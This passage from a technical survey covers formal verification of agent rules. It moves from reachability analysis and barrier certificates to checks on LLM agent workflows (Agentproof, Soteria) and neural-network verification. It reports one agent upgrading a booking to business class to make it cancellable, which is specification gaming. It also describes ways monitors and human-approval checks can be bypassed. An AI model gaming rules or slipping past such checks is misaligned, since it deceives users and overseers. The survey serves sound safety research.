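Jumps reduce precision more, because the part of a zonotope that satisfies a guard is usually not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a new shape each time. Li and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated controller that reads a position 100 times a second. When they modelled the readings as part of the flow, the set after one second was 1.2 times as large as the starting set. When they modelled each reading as a jump, it was 105 times as large, and the calculation took 16 times as long. The tank's automaton also has a jump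 at every reading, but it loses no precision because an interval cut at 7 is still an interval.

In another experiment, vehicles drive in a line and each brakes when one ahead comes within 18 metres. The mandate is that no vehicle comes within 1 metre of the one in front, and the true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. Li and colleagues compared Verse, which uses boxes, with JuliaReach, which uses tighter shapes:

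| Vehicles | Mode combinations visited by Verse | Verse, time | Verse, gap proved | JuliaReach, time | JuliaReach, gap proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 11.1 m | 78 s | 11.9 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 7.7 m | 243 s | 11.9 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 4.3 m | 447 s | 12.0 m |

Verse is much faster, partly because it checks only the combinations of modes that the vehicles can reach. But uncertainty about when each vehicle brakes carries over to the one behind it, so the gap that Verse can prove shrinks by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. If that continued, the gap for five vehicles would be about 0.8 metres, and Verse would reject a safe line of cars because of accumulated error.

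Loose sets also slow the analysis because they include states that satisfy guards no real run satisfies. On an imported road network with three cars, Verse explored 7 combinations of modes in 41 seconds with one method of advancing the sets, and 49 combinations in 2,003 seconds with a looser method.

When the sets stay tight enough, Verse handles fairly large problems. It checked seven cars, each with four continuous variables, in 90 seconds on a laptop. In older runs from 2023, it took 11 seconds on a linear benchmark with 273 variables, compared with 24 for the tool CORA and 42 for JuliaReach. But on a model of a gearbox, whose parts often collide and cause jumps, Verse's final set was more than 1,900 times as large as the starting set, while JuliaReach's was about twice as large as the starting set.

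Verse can accept a simulator in place of equations. Its usual method then uses simulated runs to fit a bound on how far neighbouring runs drift apart. The reachable sets it computes are sound only if this bound also holds for runs that were not simulated.

### Proving that a violation is real

To prove a violation, a tool can compute an *inner approximation*, a set that contains only reachable states but may omit some. If this set overlaps the unsafe region, the system can break the mandate.

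For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues' algorithm computes both an outer and an inner approximation in one calculation. An expert usually has to choose the length of the time step and the number of generators, but this algorithm sets them automatically so that the computed set never extends beyond the exact one by more than a distance the user has chosen. Shrinking the computed set by that distance gives the inner approximation. Suppose a tool computes that the tank's level lies between 5.8 and 8.3, with an error of at most 0.5 at each end. The true maximum is then at least 7.8, which doesn't show whether the rules obey the mandate. If the tool reduces the error to 0.2 and still computes a maximum of 8.3, the water can reach at least 8.1, so the rules break the mandate.

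The algorithm keeps improving the accuracy until the outer set no longer overlaps the unsafe region or the inner set does. It reached a verdict on benchmarks from several fields without manual tuning. If the exact set just touches the unsafe region, no finite accuracy is enough to decide.

Another way is to find the starting state that leads to the violation and simulate the system from there. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2020) uses *polynomial zonotopes*, in which the factors αᵢ can be multiplied together, so the sets can have curved edges. Each starting state corresponds to particular values of these factors, and the calculation preserves this link, which is lost when the sets are boxes. Putting the same values into the final set leaves only the states that this start can lead to, plus some error. An engineer can therefore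 look for the values that give states furthest inside the unsafe region and read off the corresponding starting state, without repeating the analysis for each possible start.

### Proofs that avoid computing the set

An inductive invariant proves a finite model safe without a list of its reachable states. Its continuous counterpart is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

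- B is at most 0 in every starting state;
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state;
- B never rises along a flow, and no jump takes it from 0 or less to more than 0.

No run can then get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the tank with a closing threshold of 6, one can use the highest level the water could reach by the next reading, minus the limit:

B = x + 2(1 − τ) − 8 with the valve open, and B = x − 8 with the valve closed

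With the valve open, x rises at a rate of at most 2 while 2(1 − τ) falls at a rate of 2, so B never rises. With the valve closed, B falls. If the agent reads a level below 6 and leaves the valve open, τ returns to 0 and B becomes x − 6, which is below 0. Closing the valve leaves B unchanged, and opening it at level 3 or less makes B at most −3. The tank starts with B = −3, which completes the proof for all time rather than a fixed horizon. The proof fails with a threshold of 7, because resetting τ at a reading of 6.9 can raise B from −1.1 to 0.9.

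The hard part is finding B. A program can fix the general form of B, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and solve for the coefficients. If this search fails, the system may still be safe, because a function of another form might work.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, lets a person supply the key conditions and checks every step of the proof, and researchers have also used it for a car with a neural controller. It can reason about symbols as well as numbers. Let the tank close its valve at c or above, take in at most r units per second, read the level every T seconds and have a limit of L. As long as it starts within the limit with the valve closed, and opens the valve only at levels below c, one proof covers every tank for which

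c + rT ≤ L

This formula gives the designer the rule for choosing the threshold, which a reachability run for one set of numbers does not. But the proof may require an expert's time.

Engineers also use the idea behind barrier certificates to choose a system's actions. They use a *control barrier function* to build a filter that changes a controller's command as little as possible while keeping the state inside a safe set. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) describes such a filter for power grids and uses reachability analysis to check grids fitted with it. In one case, the load on a four-generator grid grew by 2 percent over 0.4 seconds. A computation with zonotopes showed that all four generator voltages would stay within 5 percent of normal for the full 1.5-second horizon.

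That certificate applies only if the load stays within 1 percent of its forecast. Albustami and colleagues first considered every load whose changes stayed within certain limits, but those limits let the load grow to thousands of times its normal value within the horizon. In a harsher test than the certified case, the load on a larger simulated grid grew by 15 percent. The filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6, by their measure, but could not prevent it because the equipment it controlled could not change the voltage enough.

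### Checking while the system runs

All these checks can be done before the system is switched on, and small problems with short horizons can also be checked quickly enough during operation. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Every 50 milliseconds, the car's main controller proposes a steering command. The checker uses four variables for position, speed and heading to compute where the car could be during the next second if it keeps to that command. If the resulting boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a simpler safety controller takes over. The main controller resumes control after 30 safe proposals in a row.

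The checker has 25 milliseconds for each decision. It begins with coarse time steps and, if time remains, halves them and repeats the computation, which removes some false alarms. On the car's computer, it took about 10 milliseconds on average and almost never missed its deadline.

In simulated races, this arrangement eliminated collisions for a controller that follows the centre line, which had crashed in every run in several settings without the checker. It was less effective for a neural network that steered by camera, which in one setting crashed in every run without the checker and in 80 percent of runs with it. In one slow-speed setting, a third controller had no collisions in ten runs without the checker but collided in all ten with it.

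Musau and colleagues had not verified the safety controller, so switching to it in time did not guarantee that the car would avoid a crash. A check that looks only one second ahead can also miss a crash that is already unavoidable but happens just after that second. Extending the horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in further experiments, but the safety controller then drove the car much more of the time.

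Uncertainty about the car itself had a similar effect. When the car had to estimate its own position and its physical constants could be off by 45 percent, the boxes covered about 240 times as much area as with exact constants. The checker then rejected nearly everything, so the main controller drove less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent with exact constants.

### Models that contain the measured behaviour

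A sound check covers only the behaviour in the model, such as an inflow of at most 2 units per second. Engineers can choose such ranges from measurements so that the model's reachable sets contain the real system's behaviour. A model is *reachset-conformant* if, for every permitted starting state and input, it can produce every output that the real system can. Any safety property that holds for the model's outputs then also holds for the system's.

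In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) build such models in three stages. They first fit an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome, then add uncertain terms to its equations. Finally, they use an optimization program to choose ranges for these terms that keep the reachable sets small but large enough to contain every measurement.

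They tried this on a car brake under eight conditions, including wet and corroded surfaces, with 100 measurements over 1.5 seconds in each. A model fitted to six of the tests also contained all the measurements from the other two. This is encouraging, but it is far from containing everything the brake can do. If an engineer fits p ranges to n tests, the expected probability that the model contains a new test of the same kind is at least

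1 − p / (n + 1)

With six ranges and six tests, this guarantees only 1/7, or about 14 percent. A guarantee of 99 percent would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees need many more tests, with more varied brake commands, since all eight tests used the same command.

They also proved that conformance still holds when engineers connect models of separate parts in sequence, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A supplier can therefore measure one component before the whole system exists. However, the combined model of the brake was looser than a model fitted to the whole brake at once.

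A model can stop conforming to a system after the system changes. When Lützow and colleagues doubled how strongly the brake's software reacts to an error in pressure, the pressure rose faster and left the old model's reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They widened the ranges to contain the new measurements, after which the reachability check had to run again.

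## Rejecting and repairing rules that fail the check

The result of a check determines whether a rule specification may go into use and, if not, what its designer should do next. Safe rules sometimes fail and useless rules sometimes pass, so both results need further examination.

### Three verdicts

A check can end in three ways:

- *Pass.* The checker has shown that no reachable state lies in the unsafe region U.
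- *Proved violation.* The checker has found a run of the model from a starting state into U.
- *Undecided.* The checker has neither. It may have run out of time or memory, or its over-approximation may overlap U without any run to account for the overlap.

A strict gate accepts rules only if they pass the check. This delays some good rules, because rules the checker can't decide may well be safe. But if the gate also accepted undecided rules, acceptance would no longer mean that the model can't break the mandate. The gate would also accept a rule base too complex for the checker to finish analyzing, while rejecting a simple one with a known fault. Someone could then get bad rules accepted just by making the checker time out.

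After a proved violation, the designer usually changes the rules. After an undecided result, the first thing to change is the analysis.

### From a counterexample to a repair

The forward search rejected the tank rules that close the valve at level 8 instead of 7, giving the run 5, 4, 3, 5, 7, 9 as a counterexample. The designer can find the fault by reading this run backward. The water rose from 7 to 9 because the valve was open and the inflow happened to be high. The designer can't change the inflow, because it belongs to the environment model. But the agent left the valve open at level 7, and closing it would have lowered the water to 6. One step earlier, at level 5, the open valve was harmless because the water could rise only to 7. The rules therefore need to close the valve at level 7. Moving the threshold back to 7 does this, and the repaired rules pass the check.

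A repair that blocks only the counterexample can leave other runs that break the mandate, possibly thousands of them. In this counterexample the water had just risen by 2, so the designer might add the rule "at level 7, close the valve if the last rise was 2". That blocks this run, but the next check returns 5, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, in which the water reaches 7 by a rise of 1.

It is safer to work out which actions are acceptable in each state. An open valve can add 2 to the water level, so the agent may keep the valve open only at level 6 or less. Closing it is always acceptable because the water then falls. Any set of rules within these limits satisfies the mandate, so the designer can choose among them on other grounds. This repair is possible because the designer can find and rewrite individual rules, whereas engineers repairing a neural controller have to adjust learned numbers.

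Sometimes the run exposes a fault outside the rules. The environment model may allow something that can't happen, like the sudden drop in Pakonen's counterexample, or the mandate may forbid something its author would accept. The designer should then correct the model or the mandate instead of the rules.

### False alarms and refinement

To save work, a checker can put states into groups and search the groups instead. It allows a step from one group to another if any state in the first has a step to any state in the second. Every real run then follows some run of groups, so if the groups pass the check, the rules do too. An alarm may be false, because a run of groups can enter a group at one state and leave it from another, even if no real step connects the two.

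Take the original tank, whose valve closes at 7, and group the levels as 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10, each with the valve open or closed. There are now six groups instead of 22 states. One run of groups is

4–6 closed, 4–6 closed, 0–3 closed, 4–6 open, 7–10 open.

The last group contains levels 9 and 10, so it overlaps U and the checker raises an alarm. To test the alarm, the checker replays the run with real states. Write G₀, G₁, … for the groups in the run. The replay computes

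S₀ = I ∩ G₀ and Sᵢ₊₁ = Post(Sᵢ) ∩ Gᵢ₊₁

The sets are {5 closed}, {4 closed}, {3 closed}, {4 open, 5 open} and {7 open}. The replay ends at level 7, which the mandate allows, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because the last group contains both levels the water reaches and levels it doesn't.

The checker can split the group 7–10 into 7–8 and 9–10. From 4–6 the water rises to 8 at most, and from 7–8 the agent closes the valve and the water falls. No step leads from a reachable group into 9–10, so the rules pass.

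*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this procedure:

1. Search the groups. If no reachable group overlaps U, pass the rules.
2. Otherwise, take a run of groups that ends in an overlap and replay it with real states.
3. If the replay reaches U, reject the rules and show the designer the run.
4. If it doesn't, split a group so that this false alarm can't recur, and start again.

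For the faulty rules that close the valve at 8, the same procedure first splits the top group and then finds a run through 7–8 into 9–10. This time the replay succeeds and produces 5, 4, 3, 5, 7, 9.

How long this takes depends heavily on where the checker splits the groups. The search on the original tank could also have returned a shorter run of groups that goes straight from 4–6 closed to 0–3 closed. Its replay fails at the first step, because the water falls from 5 to 4, not 3. Separating level 4 from levels 5 and 6 removes that run but leaves the overlap at the top, so the checker needs at least one more round. The rounds must end in a finite model, at the latest when every state has its own group, but in an infinite model the checker may keep splitting forever without reaching a verdict.

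When quantities are continuous, the replay requires searching for a starting state and inputs that cause the overlap. Kochdumper and colleagues call this search falsification. They note that for linear systems whose inputs change only at fixed times, earlier researchers extracted the starting state and inputs from the computed sets by solving a linear program.

### Empty passes

The agent that never opens the valve passes the check and leaves the tank empty, because the mandate contains a prohibition and no duty.

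A second limit, "the level never falls below 2", adds levels 0 and 1 to U. The agent that never opens the valve now fails with the run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, while the original rules pass because the water never drops below 3. If the agent must act by a certain time, an observer that counts steps also detects a failure to act.

A mistake in the model can also make a pass meaningless. Suppose the engineer leaves out the steps for an open valve. The search stops at level 3 after finding three states, and any rules for higher levels pass without the checker applying them. To catch such mistakes, the engineer can test whether the model reaches levels it should, such as level 7, which the real tank reaches every day. The engineer temporarily declares level 7 forbidden and expects the check to fail. If it passes, the model can't reach that level and needs correcting.

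In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) checked a calendar agent in both ways. The agent is a language model that can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books a treatment appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, which reveals the user's illness. The researchers derived a prohibition on sending anyone an email that contains data private from them, and a duty to email every attendee immediately after each change to an event. They modelled the tools and messages in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all runs up to a fixed length.

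The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data without the policies, but found none with them. It could still find runs in which the agent created an event, moved it and emailed the participants, so the policies didn't pass the check merely by stopping the agent from working. The search was bounded, so the result doesn't cover longer runs.

Prohibitions and duties can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues consider a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. An agent that has to list events to find a scheduling clash could then never send the required notices. Checking the prohibition alone would not reveal this conflict.

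### Certificates, and checking again after every change

A customer may not want to trust the supplier's checker, or may be unable to run it. The supplier can then deliver the rules with a certificate, as tools in the hardware competition do. This is a set of states C, and a small program can confirm that it meets three conditions:

I ⊆ C, Post(C) ⊆ C and C ∩ U = ∅

For the tank, C can again be "the level is at most 8".

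Proof-carrying code applies this idea to programs. As Felty (2002) explains in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code*, the customer first sets a safety policy, such as "read only memory that the program is permitted to read". The producer compiles the program, uses the machine code to derive a logical statement that implies the policy, and sends the code with a proof of the statement. The customer derives the statement again from the received code and checks the proof against it, which ensures that the proof is about the program that will run. The customer doesn't have to trust the compiler or the program that found the proof.

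Tampering with the code usually makes the proof fail. If the proof still holds, the altered code is safe too, although it may no longer do what its producer intended. Each time the program starts, the customer must also confirm that the proof's assumptions about the starting state hold. In Felty's example, a program that adds up a list of numbers is safe only if the caller passes it a proper list.

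A certificate makes it quick to recheck the rules after a change. If the designer lowers the tank's closing threshold from 7 to 6, the old certificate still meets the three conditions, so the checker doesn't need to search for a new one. If the designer raises the threshold to 8, the step from 7 to 9 leaves C and the certificate fails. The new rules might still be safe, because a different set might meet the conditions, so the checker has to search again.

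Designers should repeat the check even after a change that looks harmless. The extra rule that opened the tank's valve on request was reasonable by itself, but it could still let the water reach 9. A language-model agent may also revise its own memory, plans and instructions during a task, as Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software*, so the version that passed the check may not be the one that acts.

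### Proof as evidence in aviation

Aviation regulators already accept formal proof in place of some tests. Software in commercial aircraft has to meet the DO-178 standard, and the late 2011 version, DO-178C, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A circular from the US aviation regulator, FAA's *AC 20-115C* (2013), lists the supplement as a document manufacturers can use. Its successor, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes its approach as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project summary, a company can now get credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative method.

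Airbus had to make that justification under the earlier rules. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how the company replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes down what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, a programmer writes the function in C, and a theorem prover tries to show that the code meets the description. Airbus found that this took less effort overall than testing, in particular because it made maintenance easier. Its engineers built the prover into the standard development tools, so they can repeat the proofs automatically when the software changes.

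Dassault-Aviation experimented with proving that abnormal inputs can't break the assumptions inside its flight control software. There were a few hundred such assumptions, in program units of about 50,000 lines each. A tool that computes over-approximations of the program's values proved about 85 percent of the assumptions, and theorem provers handled the rest.

DO-333 attaches conditions to this credit. Test engineers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised. With a proof there is no such measurement, so the company has to do four other things:

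- prove every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of a sensor;
- show that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions;
- show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on;
- look for code that no requirement calls for, by review or by analysis other than formal analysis.

DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools. A company that proves a property of source code must also show that the property holds for the compiled program, so Airbus analyses the compiler's output. Airbus still tests how the parts of the software work together, because engineers write the requirements at that level in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot warn that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. A set of agent rules raises the same issues, with the environment model in place of the sensor ranges and the rule engine in place of the compiler.

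Cofer and Miller wrote *DO-333 Case Studies* for companies new to formal verification. It applies theorem proving, model checking and over-approximation to a flight guidance system and describes the evidence each method produces.

### Searching the workflows of language-model agents

Nobody can list the rules inside a language model, but developers often put the model inside an explicit workflow that determines which tools it can call and when, and a checker can analyse that workflow. In Barke and Murali's example, a call to a refund tool can have a valid order number and amount and still be wrong because the workflow hasn't yet established that the return arrived. They propose over-approximating the agent's possible states and flagging every path on which an action becomes available before the evidence it requires. Their essay sets out a research agenda and doesn't report a working tool.

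Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built a tool that does part of this. It reads workflows written with four common agent-building libraries (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). Developers describe workflows differently in each library. For example, they list steps and connections in LangGraph, but in CrewAI they list tasks, whose order sets the connections. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph, with each node labelled as a model call, a tool, a branching point, a human step and so on. The researchers needed about 60 lines to write the same model of one eight-node workflow by hand for an existing model checker.

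The tool then checks for six defects: end points that no path reaches, steps that cannot reach any end point, steps with no way out, incorrectly labelled branches, tool steps that name no tool, and workflows without a human step. When a check fails, the tool prints a path that shows the defect. In an email assistant, for example, the path runs from the start through classification and the handler for normal mail to a drafting step that the developer forgot to connect to "send". Someone who tested the assistant only with urgent mail would miss this defect.

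The basic human check tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A stricter optional version deletes all the human steps and searches the remaining graph from its start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that pays refunds, the path it found bypasses human approval.

For mandates about the order of events, Agentproof turns each policy into an observer and searches the product of the observer and the graph. The researchers wrote 15 policies and also tested them on 180 random runs. The search found every violation of the forbidden-tool and follow-up policies that appeared in the random runs, plus one that did not, in which no human review followed an email draft.

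The main results come from 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, including a brainstorming loop with no exit, and ten had no human step. The researchers put in typical mistakes on purpose, so these figures show that the tool can find such defects but not how common they are. The six structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

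The human check is the weakest part. In LangGraph workflows, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It mistakes an approval step called "manager_signoff" for a model call and raises a false alarm. The same rule would count an automatic step called "humanize_text" as human approval, which is worse because a workflow without any approval could pass.

Many of the ten findings are also debatable. Xavier and colleagues report one false positive and a precision of 75 percent, excluding the cases they considered arguable. That implies three clear violations and six arguable cases.

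The researchers haven't measured how often the order-of-events search raises false alarms. It treats every path through the workflow as possible, even if the conditions on two of its branches contradict each other. Suppose a workflow skips review only for amounts under 50 euros and later pays by bank transfer only for amounts over 100. The search would still report a transfer without review. The refinement procedure above could remove such alarms, and the researchers list using the branch conditions as future work.

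The policies can also be mistranslated into formulas. One policy is meant to require approval for a software deployment, but its formula requires the approval to come after the deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterward satisfies it. A single unapproved deployment also passes, because the observer that the paper defines for this form of policy reaches its *violated* state only if the workflow deploys a second time without approval in between. The policy language has no "before" operator, which this mandate needs. The researchers say that all 15 policies fit their language, and acknowledge that the same team wrote both the policies and the language.

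### Making an agent repair its plan

Agentproof leaves the repair to the developer. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the language model make the repair before it acts, separately for each task. This is meant to avoid a weakness of filters that only block actions, which can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an extreme case in which a filter stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that this finding comes from a single study.

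Soteria needs formal rules for each field of work. A language model drafts them from the company's written policy, and people correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three fields and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. Each tool also has a contract listing what must be true before a call and what is guaranteed afterwards.

When a task arrives, the model writes a plan as a small transition system, with steps, tool calls and conditions on the branches. Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which has to prove three things:

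- every tool call meets its contract;
- every step is reachable, and the plan can't get stuck at any of them;
- every path through the plan obeys the policy rules.

The first proof works with reachable states. Let Σ(s) be a formula that describes everything that can be true when the plan arrives at step s. If the plan calls a tool there under the branch condition g, and the tool requires P, Dafny has to prove

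Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

For the policy rules, Soteria adds to the state a record of all earlier calls, much like an observer. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a trip, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. In He and colleagues' example, the model's plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. At the end of that path, the record contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Dafny therefore can't prove that the plan obeys the rule, and Soteria sends the plan back with a message identifying the rule. The model can revise the plan up to eight times.

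Ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations make this easier. In one experiment, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it couldn't.

If no version passes, Soteria goes ahead with the plan that satisfied the most checks and warns the model about the rules that remain unproved. Even a fully verified plan is only guidance, because the model may call any tool at any time. A separate monitor therefore examines each call before it happens. It adds the proposed call to the record of the task so far and blocks the call if the resulting record would break a rule. The model then searches the rest of the plan for another way forward. Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that isn't in the plan.

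He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models. It had no violations on any task, while none of the four alternatives, three guardrail systems and a model with no guardrail, got above 93 percent of tasks without a violation. Results from the airline tasks show where that came from:

| Version of Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
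|---|---|---|---|---|
| unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| plan verified in Dafny | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| the same, with the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

"Success" means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule. Verifying the plans raised the share of tasks without a violation by only a few percentage points, and the monitor accounted for the rest of the increase. Since nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification when it had sub-plans, most of its remaining violations probably came from departing from the plan.

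The monitor's perfect score of 100 percent is less surprising given that the researchers counted violations of the same rules the monitor enforces. While reviewing the results, they also corrected rules they had formalized wrongly and added missing ones. The score therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the rules capture the company's policy.

The monitor can't guarantee duties in the same way, because it can block a forbidden call but can't force the model to make a required one. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verified plan includes this step, but the monitor checks whether the agent did it only at the end of the task, which is too late to prevent an omission.

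Together, the plans and the monitor helped the agents finish more work within the rules. The table gives success rates for the best alternative and then for Soteria. The first two columns cover customer service tasks, and the third covers longer jobs from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files and documents.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
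| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

These figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 51 percent and the best alternative 48, a difference that could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent of the tasks without any guardrail, but most of those involved a violation. With Soteria, it completed 19 percent. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost per task for Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents.

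### What the model itself writes

Agentproof checks the connections between steps but not what the model produces at each one. If a workflow sends every complaint to a model and then to a human, the tool can confirm the route, but the model's output may still contain an insult to the customer or a false summary for the reviewer. The model's output may also determine which path the workflow takes at a branching point, and Agentproof can't check whether that path is the right one, even though it covers them all.

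Soteria's checks are more detailed, but they cover only tool calls. They don't cover what the agent tells a customer between calls, so an agent could promise a refund that the policy forbids and never issue it. When a plan leaves a judgement to the model, such as picking suitable flights, Soteria checks the answer only against a condition written into the plan, for example that each flight has enough seats. Another airline rule requires a refund amount to be derived from the reservation. The monitor checks only that the amount depends on data from an earlier lookup, so it would also accept twice the correct amount.

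A model can also satisfy a rule in a way the rule's author didn't foresee. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini, working without a guardrail, had to cancel two reservations and upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the model full credit. Soteria would have stopped the model because it hadn't checked whether any flights had already been flown. But the formal eligibility rule accepts any reservation that the latest lookup shows as business class, so that rule alone would have allowed the cancellation.

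A checker can also miss harmful acts because it doesn't record them. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that has to read a message before replying to it. If it reads the message, leaks a password and then replies, it obeys the rule, and a log that records only reading and sending shows nothing wrong. They suggest forbidding every kind of action that the rules don't expressly allow. That would stop the leak if the agent needed a separate tool for it, but not if it put the password in the reply.

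## Checking agents that contain neural networks

A trained neural network has no written conditions for a checker to turn into steps. Suppose the tank's owner replaces the three rules with a network that reads the level x, computes a number y and opens the valve if y is positive:

y = 1 − ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(x − 6)

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks combine many such units, called neurons, usually in layers, and training sets the numbers in them. This network has only two neurons, so a person can work out by hand that y falls from 1 at level 4 to −1 at level 6, and that the valve opens at any level below 5, but nobody can work out such a rule by hand for a network with thousands of neurons.

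A checker can still calculate what the network does over a whole set of inputs. In the continuous model of the tank, the level stays below 8 if the agent closes the valve at every reading of 6 or more, so the checker has to show that y is not positive for any x from 6 to 10. Most agents have no such simple condition, so the checker bounds the network's output over all the states the agent could be in, feeds the possible actions into the environment model, computes the states that can follow, and repeats.

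### Bounding a network's output

Interval arithmetic is the quickest method. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. For levels from 6 to 10, the tank's first neuron lies between 2 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, so y lies between 1 − 6 + 0 = −5 and 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. In fact, y is −1 at all these levels. The upper bound is too high because it combines the first neuron's value at level 6 with the second neuron's value at level 10.

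The same thing happens with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The difference is always 0, but each term ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. In a network with many layers, such errors compound from layer to layer.

An exact method splits each ReLU into two cases, input positive or not. Once the checker fixes a case for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming gives its exact range. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many neurons can be in only one case for the inputs being checked, as with both of the tank's neurons at levels above 6.

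*Bound propagation* is a compromise. It encloses each neuron between two linear formulas in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. Both of the tank's neurons are on above level 6, so the checker can substitute x − 4 and x − 6, and it gets y = −1 exactly. For x between −1 and 1, where a ReLU can be on or off, it can use

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

Subtracting one such neuron from the other gives a range from −1/2 to 1/2, half as wide as before. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 would have given the range −1 to 1 again, so good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

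*Branch-and-bound* combines propagation with splitting. If the bounds are inconclusive, the checker splits one neuron into its two cases, or the input range into two parts, and computes new bounds for each. In the example, both neurons are off when x is negative and both equal x when x is positive, so a single split gives exactly 0. The checker splits further only where the bounds are too loose, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many splits.

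### How well tools check a single decision

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools on single passes through a network. Each query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, for example that every image very close to a given photo gets the right label. The tool has to prove the condition or find an input that breaks it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on the 3,373 queries of the main track. The winner, αβ-CROWN, runs bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors:

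| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Violated | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
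| Whole main track | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |

The overall share is slightly inflated because almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, it is 91 percent. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some queries on the largest network let only one pixel change, whereas the transformer queries let every pixel change slightly, and the people who proposed them had removed those that a quick method could settle.

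In one set of 100 networks, each network encodes a logic formula, and a violating input exists exactly when that formula can be true. Checking networks is therefore at least as hard as SAT. The set is also useful for testing the tools, because its author knows the right answers.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. αβ-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 answers, gave no such answers. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

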